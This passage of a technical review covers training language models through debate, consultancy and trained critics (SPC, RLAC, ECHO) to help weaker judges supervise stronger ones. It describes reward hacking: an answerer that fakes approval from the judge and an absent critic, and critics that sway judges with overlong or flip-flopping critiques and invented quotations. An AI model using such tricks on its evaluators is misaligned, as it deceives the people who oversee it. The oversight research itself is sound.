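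Their closest control is a model trained as an ordinary solver, also with an adapter, and copied into all six positions. It scored 41.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from the specialised team's score (p = 0.28). Any advantage of training for the separate roles is therefore small. The debate also uses about 34,000 tokens per question, and the paper does not compare it with a simple vote that uses as many tokens.

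### TRACER's one-role controls

*TRACER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the four-cell comparison. In its system, a proposer answers, and a reviewer judges the answer and gives one short reason. After the first answer, a *controller* for each role decides whether that role speaks or skips its turn, for up to five turns in all.

The controllers learn by *regret matching*. For each turn number and running total of the reviewer's verdicts, a controller adds up how much better speaking would have been than its current policy, and does the same for skipping. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's total, counting negative totals as zero. If the totals are 6 for skipping and 2 for speaking, it skips three times out of four. The proposer's controller gains from skipping when the current answer is right, so training pushes it to leave right answers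 alone.

The proposer gets a reward of +1 or −1 for its answer, as does the reviewer for its verdict. Both train with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates based on the probability of the whole output rather than of each token. These are the GSM8K accuracies, in per cent.

| What learns | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.53 | 88.48 |
| Proposer and controllers | 76.95 | 81.95 |
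| Reviewer and controllers | 77.03 | 82.03 |
| Proposer, reviewer and controllers | 88.02 | 89.01 |

Taken at face value, the interaction between training the two roles is very large, at 18.6 points with Phi-3 and 13.5 with Qwen. Training either role alone makes the system much worse than no training, while training both makes it better. But the controllers also learn in every row except the first, which complicates the comparison.

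The one-role scores are also suspiciously low. Without the reviewer, the Phi-3 proposer scored 77.4 per cent using five calls per problem, while an ordinary Phi-3 solver trained with GSPO scored 87.95 per cent with one. Removing the reviewer can hardly explain a loss of more than 10 points on problems the model can solve alone, so the one-role systems may have been poorly adapted to running without a partner. In four of the nine controls that remove or randomise one component, including both one-role runs, the Phi-3 and Qwen scores differ by exactly 5.00 points, which would be a strange coincidence in separate runs. These controls are therefore weak evidence that the two roles need each other.

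A single trained solver is a more informative comparison. With Phi-3, the full system scores 0.07 points higher than the solver on GSM8K, a difference of one problem, and uses about 960 tokens per problem compared with the solver's 276. With Qwen, it scores 0.8 points higher than the better of two single-model controls, but the untrained model scored 91.6 per cent when its prompt included worked examples.

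TRACER's average score on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA is higher than the trained solvers' average. However, the solvers scored below 10 per cent on GPQA's four-choice questions, where random guessing would score about 25. Many of their outputs probably contained no readable choice, so the average exaggerates the difference in reasoning.

Li and colleagues also reran MAPoRL. It scored 84.2 per cent on GSM8K with Phi-3 and 83.9 with Qwen, while single solvers trained with GSPO scored 88.0 and 87.4. But the debaters in this rerun saw only one another's final answers, not the reasoning or the scorer's estimates, so they couldn't have noticed, as the debaters in the serum problem did, that a wrong answer contained the right numbers of arms and legs.

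## Opposing debaters trained to persuade a judge

In *competitive debate*, two models argue before a judge, whose verdict determines their rewards. Either each side defends its own answer and attacks the other's, or one side answers and the other argues that the answer is wrong. One side's gain is the other's loss, whereas cooperative debaters all benefit when the group gets the answer right. Both debaters learn, usually as two copies of one model. The judge normally stays frozen, whereas the verifier in a prover–verifier game is also trained.

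Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of training in 2018 for questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. If an opponent can point out flaws that the judge would have missed, false answers become hard to defend, and the safest way to win is to give a true one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) state in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Otherwise, training may make both sides better at exploiting the judge's weaknesses, because it rewards persuading the judge rather than being right.

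### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses hard multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defends the right answer and the other defends the most tempting wrong one. Both can read the whole story, but the judge sees only their speeches, in which genuine quotations from the story are marked. Each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

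The judge is GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on the verdicts of human judges in earlier debates. Before this training, its confidence was poorly calibrated, and it agreed 72 per cent of the time with a debater who argued unopposed. It never trained on speeches by the debaters in this experiment.

The debaters are copies of Llama-3-8B. The model first trains on debates by people and GPT-4, then on debates against itself. In each self-play debate, one side writes two alternative speeches at every turn, which produces four complete transcripts. The reward for a speech is the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the transcripts that contain the speech. The rewards don't depend on which answer is right.

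Ordinary DPO records only which of two outputs is better. Arnesen and colleagues also use the size of the difference, by training the model towards a target probability that speech 0 is better than speech 1:

target = σ( γ × reward₀ − γ × reward₁ ), with γ = 7.

If one opening speech leads to an average confidence of 0.8 and the alternative to 0.6, the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. For confidences of 0.62 and 0.60, the target is only 0.53, so the model learns little from a near tie. Each of the two rounds of training added 7,512 such pairs of speeches.

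On 433 test questions, the debater's estimated win rate against other checkpoints (versions saved during training) rose from 31 per cent before DPO to 67 per cent after it. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Earlier debate training at Anthropic had not significantly improved judge accuracy, according to Arnesen and colleagues.

The reported p-value for the 4-point gain is below 10⁻⁶, which is too small to come from one debate per question. Four points is about 17 questions. Even if all 17 changed from wrong to right and no others changed, a sign test would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The test presumably pools debates from many checkpoints. Those debates share the same questions, so the evidence may be weaker than the p-value implies.

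### Consultancy: arguing without an opponent

Stronger debaters might help the judge simply by providing more information, whether or not anyone opposes them. Michael and colleagues introduced a baseline without an opponent, called *consultancy*, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. It represents a worst case of training on human feedback, where a model learns to sound right to someone who cannot check. With people as both debaters and judges, accuracy was 84 per cent after debate and 74 per cent after consultancy. With GPT-4 as the debater, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy.

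Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant with the same method as their debaters and tested it in three formats. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over the checkpoints.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other's speeches | 75% |
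| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Most of debate's 9-point lead over single consultancy comes from letting the judge hear both sides. The other 2 points could come from the replies or from training against an opponent. One-turn debates help separate these explanations because they contain no replies and differ from one-turn double consultancy only in how the models were trained. Judges were equally accurate on both formats at first, but from halfway through training every debate checkpoint led to higher judge accuracy than every consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant except against the last consultancy checkpoint. Judges were also as accurate on one-turn debates as on two-turn ones. Training against an opponent therefore seems to have helped, while the replies made no measurable difference.

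Differences in the speeches may explain this result. After training, the debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98 per cent of the material it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. As the consultant trained, it convinced the judge more often, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

Consultants also seem to have learned what persuades one particular judge. Their win rates under the trained judge correlated at only 0.51 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with 0.98 for debaters. Debaters probably gain less from an unsupported claim because it looks weaker beside an opponent's quotations.

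These results may depend on the story being hidden, since quotations are especially valuable to a judge who can't read the text. Debaters are also assigned their answers, so the experiment measures whether the judge becomes more accurate, not whether a model learns to answer better. Finally, the model in training argues both sides of each practice debate. Without a run against a frozen opponent, we can't tell whether the opponent needed to improve.

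### An answerer and a critic before a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) measures whether the answers themselves improve. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the reward, so models can be trained on tasks without known answers. But the model being trained can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called *reward hacking*. Kirchner and colleagues saw this when the verifier's score was the prover's whole reward.

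The answerer, called Alice in the paper, solves a mathematics problem. The critic, Bob, then writes a short critique, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If it accepts the answer six times, the answerer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Known answers are used only to measure accuracy, not to calculate these rewards.

One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles with shared weights. The judge is a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resemble AIME problems, and half are held out for validation. The judge alone solves about 67 per cent of them. The model in training starts slightly below that and soon exceeds it.

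To train the answerer, the model writes several solutions to a problem and one critique of each. To train the critic, it writes one solution and several critiques. Each kind of example makes up roughly half of every batch.

Kenton and colleagues compare this with an answerer trained alone against the same judge. They also train an answerer on an outcome reward, as an approximate upper limit.

### Measuring reward hacking

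Kenton and colleagues measure reward hacking by a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. With TP and FP for the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the wrong and right answers that it rejects,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ].

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0. Suppose an answerer gets 70 of 100 problems right. At first the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.61. Later it accepts 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and the MCC falls to 0.29. The answerer's average reward, which is the share of its answers the judge accepts, rises from 0.72 to 0.92, though the answerer is no more accurate.

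A falling MCC doesn't by itself prove hacking, because a better answerer may make subtler mistakes. But subtler mistakes wouldn't explain why, when the answerer trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Validation accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 for the answerer trained alone and 77.3 with the outcome reward, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison used four debate runs, three runs of the answerer alone and one with the outcome reward.

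After its peak, accuracy stayed near its maximum with debate but declined without it. This matters more than the 2-point gain because, on tasks without known answers, nobody could see the decline in time to stop training.

The answerer's solution to one problem is an example of what it learned to do without a critic. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for the letters typed after lunch. The answerer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type some older letters before it arrives, so the correct answer is 704.

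The solution then continued with invented approval from the judge and from a critic who wasn't there, including "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted it. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of solutions contained this kind of impersonation, and by 60 per cent of the way through, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

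Debate prevented this behaviour, though the answerer still took shortcuts. In one late example, it tried to find the minimum of an expression by using the lowest value of a range it had derived. The critic objected that no valid numbers produce that value, and the judge rightly rejected the answer.

Part of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the answerer to write solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seed, so none of them shows how an answerer trained alone would behave at the lower rate. But the debate runs reached their plateau about 40 per cent of the way through and held it, so a delay alone is unlikely to explain all of the stability.

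Kenton and colleagues also prompted the answerer to give convincing wrong answers. After training, its peak accuracy was close to that of the normally prompted answerer, whether or not there was a critic, because solving the problem was the easier way to earn the reward. They call this a relatively mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that is only following a prompt.

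### When the critic misleads the judge

The critic can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The answerer's accuracy then collapsed, according to a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to a hacked judge unless something restricts the players.

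Even with a limit, the critic did not become honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them, and it learned to do so regardless of the prompt. Its objections ranged from real gaps in the reasoning to quibbles about the wording of the problem.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. Only the answerer's first response is kept after training, so false objections are tolerable if they still lead to better answers.

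In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH problems with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Debate produced more accurate answers than training the answerer alone against the judge, but less accurate answers than training with an outcome reward. When the critic had two turns, it learned to hack the judge by calling the solution correct in the first and wrong in the last, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

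Accuracy can rise even when the judge rejects most right answers, because training compares solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts right answers 20 per cent of the time and wrong ones 5 per cent, right answers still receive more reward on average. They lose this advantage when the critic's attacks succeed equally often against right and wrong answers. Wells and colleagues used only one random seed, and their methods' results no longer clearly differed when the judge was as strong as the debaters.

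Letting the answerer reply to the critique can help when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC and the answerer's accuracy held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge.

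The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations, and the answerer's rebuttals used accusations and words in all capitals. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, rebuttals showed no benefit.

### Would a frozen critic do as well?

The main comparison both adds an opposing critic and trains it, so it can't separate the effect of training the critic from the effect of having one. Separating them would require a control in which only the answerer is trained, against a frozen critic, with the same judge and word limit.

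Kenton and colleagues tried frozen critics, accessed through an API, in preliminary runs. These runs did about as well as training the answerer alone, or worse, and they conclude that training the critic alongside the answerer is essential. However, they give no figures and do not identify the critics. A frozen copy of the starting model would be a cleaner control, but it would still not isolate the effect of the critic's learning. When the answerer and critic share weights, practice at criticism may also make the model better at solving problems.

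Matches between different checkpoints show that the critic did learn. For roughly the first quarter of training, later critics won more often against the same answerer. But win rate measures how often the critic persuades the judge, and the critic can do that without helping the answerer become more accurate.

Teaching the critic to persuade the judge of the truth was harder. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the answerer and trained the critic with known answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when rewarded for giving the correct verdict itself. When rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

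An untrained critic can already help a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points. Most of this improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at assessing answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, neither condition held and the critic did not help.

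Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* varies how strongly each role is optimized to win by selecting among outputs, without updating any weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 programming problems, puzzles and formal proofs, and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then favoured solutions that scored well with a weaker judge, and compared typical critiques with the most damaging of ten.

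On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score without a critic lowered accuracy. Adding typical critiques reversed the decline, but choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference overall. The most damaging critiques did help on five of the ten problems, where a stronger critique often found a specific input on which the program failed.

This suggests that an answerer needs an opponent but the opponent needn't improve, though the test favored the untrained critic. It averaged the judge's scores over 50 critiques of each solution, while Kenton and colleagues' answerer received one critique per solution, a much noisier signal. Selection also cannot show an answerer gradually learning new ways to get past a fixed critic. A critic that works well at first might become less effective during real training, which would fit both Arcadia Alignment's result and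 the disappointing runs with frozen critics.

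## Critics trained against an opponent: SPC and RLAC

In debate training, a critic wins by persuading a judge, so a false objection can be rewarded as much as a true one. Two methods from 2025, SPC and RLAC, use an outside check to determine who wins. In SPC, one model plants an error in a correct solution and a critic has to spot it. In RLAC, a critic names the most likely fault in an answer, and a Wikipedia lookup or, when the answer is a program, a test shows whether the fault is real.

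### SPC: planting errors in correct solutions

*SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One becomes the *sneaky generator*, which rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution as an incorrect one, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover wrote whole solutions. The other becomes the critic, which judges the latest step given the problem and the solution so far. Neither copy learns to solve problems, so the game improves the critic but does not itself train a better answerer.

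Both copies begin with supervised fine-tuning on PRM800K, 800,000 solution steps that people have labelled right or wrong. For the generator, Chen and colleagues paired right and wrong steps that continue the same partial solution. GPT-4 wrote out how to turn the right step into the wrong one, using one of five kinds of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition. For the critic, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote long critiques and GPT-4o shortened them. The 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels became training examples, and the self-play that follows needs no further human labels.

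During self-play, no one has labelled the rewritten steps, so Chen and colleagues test how each one affects the model that wrote the original solution. This model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewritten step counts as an error only if the model succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one.

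As an invented example, suppose a shop raises a price of £50 by 20 per cent, then takes 20 per cent off the new price. The solver has found the new price, £60, and its next step is "The discount is 20 per cent of £60, which is £12." The generator changes this to "The discount is the same percentage, so it takes off the £10 that the shop added." All eight completions from the original step reach the right answer, £48, and all eight from the rewritten step reach £50. The rewritten step therefore passes the test and goes to the critic. The generator gets +1 and the critic −1 if the critic approves the step, and the rewards are reversed if the critic rejects it.

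A cruder rewrite might give 20 per cent of £60 as £15. If the solver corrects the error and still reaches £48 in two of the eight completions, the rewrite fails the test. The generator then gets a reward of −1, and the critic never receives the step.

The test measures whether a step does harm, which is not quite the same as whether it is wrong. A true but unhelpful step could make a weak solver fail every time. The test would count that step as an error, so the critic would lose a point for correctly approving it, and the generator would learn to write more steps like it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a similar game but compares the rewritten step with a reference step through symbolic and numerical checks. It also discards rewrites that differ too much from the original in length or wording. The generator gets +1 for an error the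 critic misses, 0 for one it catches and −1 for a step that is still correct.

The errors in that game grew subtler with training. In a problem about rolling a die twice, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly found the chance of a 2 on the second roll after an odd first roll (2/6) and after an even one (1/6), but took their plain average, 1/4. The correct answer is 2/9, because an odd first roll happens only a third of the time.

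### Accuracy by round

In each round, the critic judges a mix of planted errors and correct steps, so it can't win by rejecting everything. It writes four critiques of each planted error, and Chen and colleagues train it on pairs of right and wrong verdicts about the same step. Without this pairing, accuracy on ProcessBench after one round was 75.0 per cent instead of 76.8.

The table gives the average of the critic's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The critic judges one step at a time here, so its ProcessBench scores can't be compared with those of Tango's verifier, which had to find the first error in a whole solution.

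| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| SPC after supervised fine-tuning | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| SPC after one round | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| SPC after two rounds | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

After self-play, SPC outperforms the reasoning model that supplied its first critiques. But on DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models, the share of wrong steps it rejected fell from 64.0 to 52.8 per cent during self-play. The average of its accuracy on right and wrong steps rose only because the share of right steps it approved increased from 45.9 to 68.2 per cent.

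Most of SPC's gain on ProcessBench came before self-play had trained the critic's opponent, the generator. The first round trained the critic on errors from a generator that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and this round accounts for 6.0 of the 6.9 points. The second round used a generator trained by self-play, but it also added 6,800 training examples. A control with the same number of extra examples from the first-round generator would show whether the generator needed to improve.

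### When the opponent is too weak

The second round at first made the critic worse. Chen and colleagues had the improved generator play against the improved critic, and the resulting critic scored 72.0 per cent on ProcessBench. The generator had won only 13.2 per cent of these games, so they suggest that the critic had little new to learn and may have overfitted.

They then set the improved generator against the original critic, and it won 32.5 per cent of the games. Training the original critic on these games together with the first-round data gave the final score of 77.7. They compare this to chess, where players learn most from opponents of similar strength. If the failed version continued training from the improved critic, restarting from the original one could also have helped.

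The generator also improved, with the share of its rewrites that passed the harm test rising from 21.5 to 33.6 per cent over the two rounds. When Chen and colleagues stopped penalising harmless rewrites, the share fell to 12.1 per cent after one round, so the generator evidently needs that penalty to keep producing real errors.

### Using the critic to guide solvers

At test time, a solver writes one step at a time. The critic judges each step, and the solver rewrites a rejected step up to five times. The solver's weights don't change. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500.

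| Solver | Alone | Vote over five | Guided by SPC | Vote over five, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | 55.6 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 85.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 94.0 |

Guidance from the critic raises accuracy by about 5 to 8 points, but a majority vote over five unguided solutions does about as well. Combining the two adds 1.8 to 7.2 points over the vote alone. The comparison doesn't include guidance from the critic before self-play, so it doesn't show what self-play contributed.

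A critic from this kind of game can also help train an answerer later. Juneja and colleagues used their critic, which only labels steps right or wrong, as a reward for Gemma-3-12B. The model reached 86.8 per cent on MATH-500, against 80.0 for an outcome reward and 83.0 for a step scorer trained without an opponent. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) trains the answerer within the game. One model corrupts part of its own correct solution, then earns a reward if it still reaches the right answer.

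### RLAC: one accusation, one check

In RLAC, first released in November 2025, the critic's opponent is an ordinary answerer that learns to avoid mistakes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, designed it for long answers that could be wrong in many places. If R is 1 when an answer passes a check and 0 when it fails, the answer is fully correct exactly when the lowest R over all possible checks is 1. The training objective is therefore

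max over answerers, min over critics, of the expected R(question, answer, check chosen by the critic).

A perfect critic would always choose a check that a faulty answer fails. One well-chosen check could then replace dozens.

For a biography, the answerer writes ten versions, and for each one the critic names a claim it considers false and the sentence that contains it. In the example from the critic's prompt, a paragraph gives Einstein's birthplace as New York City, and the critic should name that claim and explain that he was born in Ulm. The validator checks that the claim appears in the sentence, then checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the answerer 0; otherwise the scores are reversed.

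DPO trains both models. The answerer learns to prefer versions that passed the check to versions that failed it. The critic generates four claims of error for each version and learns to prefer confirmed claims to rejected ones.

For code, the critic writes an input that should make the program fail. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on that input and compares their outputs. Wu and colleagues generated the reference solutions with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the model that the answerer starts from in the coding results below, and kept only those that did almost perfectly on the existing tests.

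### Accuracy and the number of checks

The table gives average results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B. FactTune-FS checks every claim, while ArmoRM is a fixed reward model that scores the whole text without looking anything up.

| Training | Right facts | Wrong facts | Share right | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
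| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC scored 1.0 to 4.2 points higher than exhaustive checking and used 3.7 to 7.1 times fewer checks across two model sizes and two biography lengths. The test covered only 50 people, so the smaller leads may be due to chance, but even equal accuracy would be a good result with so few checks. The count of checks excludes the computation needed to train and run the critic.

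On code, RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score over nine benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning with a fixed set of tests for each problem reached 55.9. RLAC ran about 192,000 tests during training, over 97 per cent fewer than the 7.86 million or so run by the fixed-test method, partly because it trained on only 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. Per problem, it ran roughly 96 tests compared with 357, or about 73 per cent fewer.

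### Freezing RLAC's critic

Wu and colleagues ran a control that Kenton and colleagues' debate study lacked. They trained only the answerer, against a frozen copy of the critic's starting model. These are their results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-4B.

| Critic | Right facts | Wrong facts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
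| Trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Training with the frozen critic gives a slightly higher share of correct facts. Wu and colleagues call this superficial because the answerer wrote fewer facts, but someone who mainly wants to avoid errors might still prefer the frozen critic. With the trained critic, the answerer kept more correct information, although the reward doesn't explicitly favor writing more facts.

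There is better evidence that the frozen critic became stale. Late in training, about 81 per cent of the claims it challenged were true, compared with about 60 per cent for the trained critic. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39. The frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones. This made little difference to accuracy, however. On HumanEval, the answerer reached 92.1 per cent with the frozen critic and 93.3 with the trained one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

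### When another model does the checking

The validator has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts on biographies with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's share.

Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, reran RLAC on tasks such as recognising humour and intentions, where answers cannot be checked with a program or an encyclopaedia. A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, served as the validator. Accuracy rose from 44.7 to 55.3 per cent on following a user's stated preferences and by about 2 points on two other tasks, but fell by about 1 point on humour. A simpler baseline, in which the frozen model judged the answers directly, did slightly better than RLAC on the two tasks with small gains. The rerun also trained the critic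 on fewer examples than the original method would have used, so the weaker validator may not be the only reason for the mixed results.

### How each side can win without improving

SPC's critic loses a point if it rejects a correct step, which discourages it from inventing faults. But it still wins if it rejects a wrong step for a false reason. DeepSeek's meta-verification addresses this problem, and RLAC avoids it by checking the specific fault that the critic names.

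RLAC's critic, however, has to accuse every answer of an error. If an answer has no faults, all four accusations fail, so there is no confirmed accusation to use as the preferred example in DPO. The critic therefore learns where an error is most likely to be, but not when to approve an answer.

SPC's generator isn't rewarded for trivial errors, which the critic catches, or for harmless ones, which fail the harm test. But its reward doesn't discourage errors that are impossible to find. RLAC's answerer isn't rewarded for planting errors, but it can give the critic less to fault by making fewer claims, as it did with the frozen critic.

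A critic that wins too easily is also a problem, because it can leave the answerer with no successful version to learn from. Suppose all ten versions of a biography contain an error. If the critic finds a real one 60 per cent of the time, all ten versions will fail for fewer than one person in a hundred. If it does so 99 per cent of the time, all ten will fail for about 90 people in a hundred, and the answerer would get no reward in those cases for cutting the number of errors from twelve to six. RLAC may therefore work partly because its critic starts out weak. But early in training, the critic's accusations were often minor or wrong, and the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's biographies dipped from 65.3 to 64.1 per cent before it began to rise.

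## Critics that are updated as the answerer improves: ECHO and actor-conditioned critics

RLAC's frozen critic ended up reporting more nonexistent errors than the trained one, yet the answerer did about as well against it. A critic can therefore become outdated without doing much harm. The amount of harm depends on how the critic is used. If its score is the answerer's reward, the answerer can learn to write wrong answers that the critic overrates. If it only gives advice, the advice may stop being useful because the answerer no longer makes the mistakes it addresses. This seems to have happened to the first critic that Polezhaev and colleagues trained for their search agent.

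### ECHO: attempt, diagnosis, retry

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, propose to keep advice useful by training the critic and the agent on the same exchanges. Each step of their method, ECHO, runs as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the task's official evaluator scores the attempt.
2. The critic reads the task, the attempt and the official score, and writes eight separate critiques.
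3. The agent starts the task again eight times, each time with one of the critiques added to its instructions, and the evaluator scores every retry.
4. GRPO updates the agent according to the scores of the retries, and the critic according to the improvement that followed each critique.

The critic receives the official score, so it doesn't need to judge whether an attempt succeeded, which is the skill the first stage of Critique-RL trains. It only has to explain the score and suggest changes. A critic trained this way might do much worse on tasks without an official score.

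With s₀ for the score of the first attempt and s₁ for the score of the retry, both between 0 and 1, the critic's reward is

ln[ (1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁) ].

A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Li and colleagues chose this curve so the critic would keep looking for small flaws in already good attempts.

In GRPO, however, the first attempt's score cancels out because it is the same for all eight critiques. The curve still changes how the retries compare. If three retries score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the gap between the top two is 25 per cent of the gap between the lower two on the plain scale, and 63 per cent on the logarithmic scale. On pass-or-fail tasks, the curve makes no difference once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. On the two environments with graded scores, using the plain improvement instead of the curve lowered the results by 2.0 to 4.3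 points.

### Results with an updated and a frozen critic

The four environments are WebShop, a simulated online shop; ALFWorld, household tasks described in text; SciWorld, simulated science experiments; and DeepSearch, questions that require several searches. The agent and the critic start from the same model. The control trains the agent alone with ordinary GRPO.

| Model and training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
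|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6.12 | 0.32 | 4.50 | 20.25 | 7.80 |
| Agent alone | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 | 70.57 |
| With frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 | 69.55 |
| With updated critic | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 | 77.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 13.98 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 15.50 | 8.25 |
| Agent alone | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 | 74.14 |
| With frozen critic | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 | 73.05 |
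| With updated critic | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 | 79.03 |

ECHO beats the agent trained alone by 7.3 points with the smaller model and 4.9 with the larger one. It took 11 to 25 per cent more training time, which is unlikely to explain gains of that size. Some of the 14-point gain on DeepSearch may come from formatting, since Li and colleagues suspect that the critic quickly taught the agent the output format that the evaluator expects.

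Freezing the critic lowers the average score by 8.3 points with the smaller model and 6.0 with the larger. (Li and colleagues give 9.25 for the smaller one, which doesn't match their own scores.) A large part of this drop comes from SciWorld, where scores fall by 14.3 and 13.4 points. On the other three environments, using a frozen critic still scores higher than using no critic in five of six cases.

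It is unclear whether staleness explains this loss. The agent's mistakes did change during training. Li and colleagues collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each, and plotted the descriptions by similarity. Failures from different phases formed fairly separate clusters on WebShop and DeepSearch, but overlapped more on ALFWorld and SciWorld. If changing mistakes were the main problem for a frozen critic, the largest losses should be on WebShop and DeepSearch, where the mistakes changed most clearly, but the largest loss by far was on SciWorld.

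A simpler explanation is that the frozen critic was poor from the start. It appears to have been the starting model with no training as a critic, so the comparison mixes the benefit of training a critic at all with the benefit of keeping it up to date. Training the critic before freezing it would help separate the two, as it would for RL Tango, whose frozen verifier had much the same weakness. The training curves give some support to the staleness explanation, because on WebShop the run with the frozen critic looked strong early and fell behind later.

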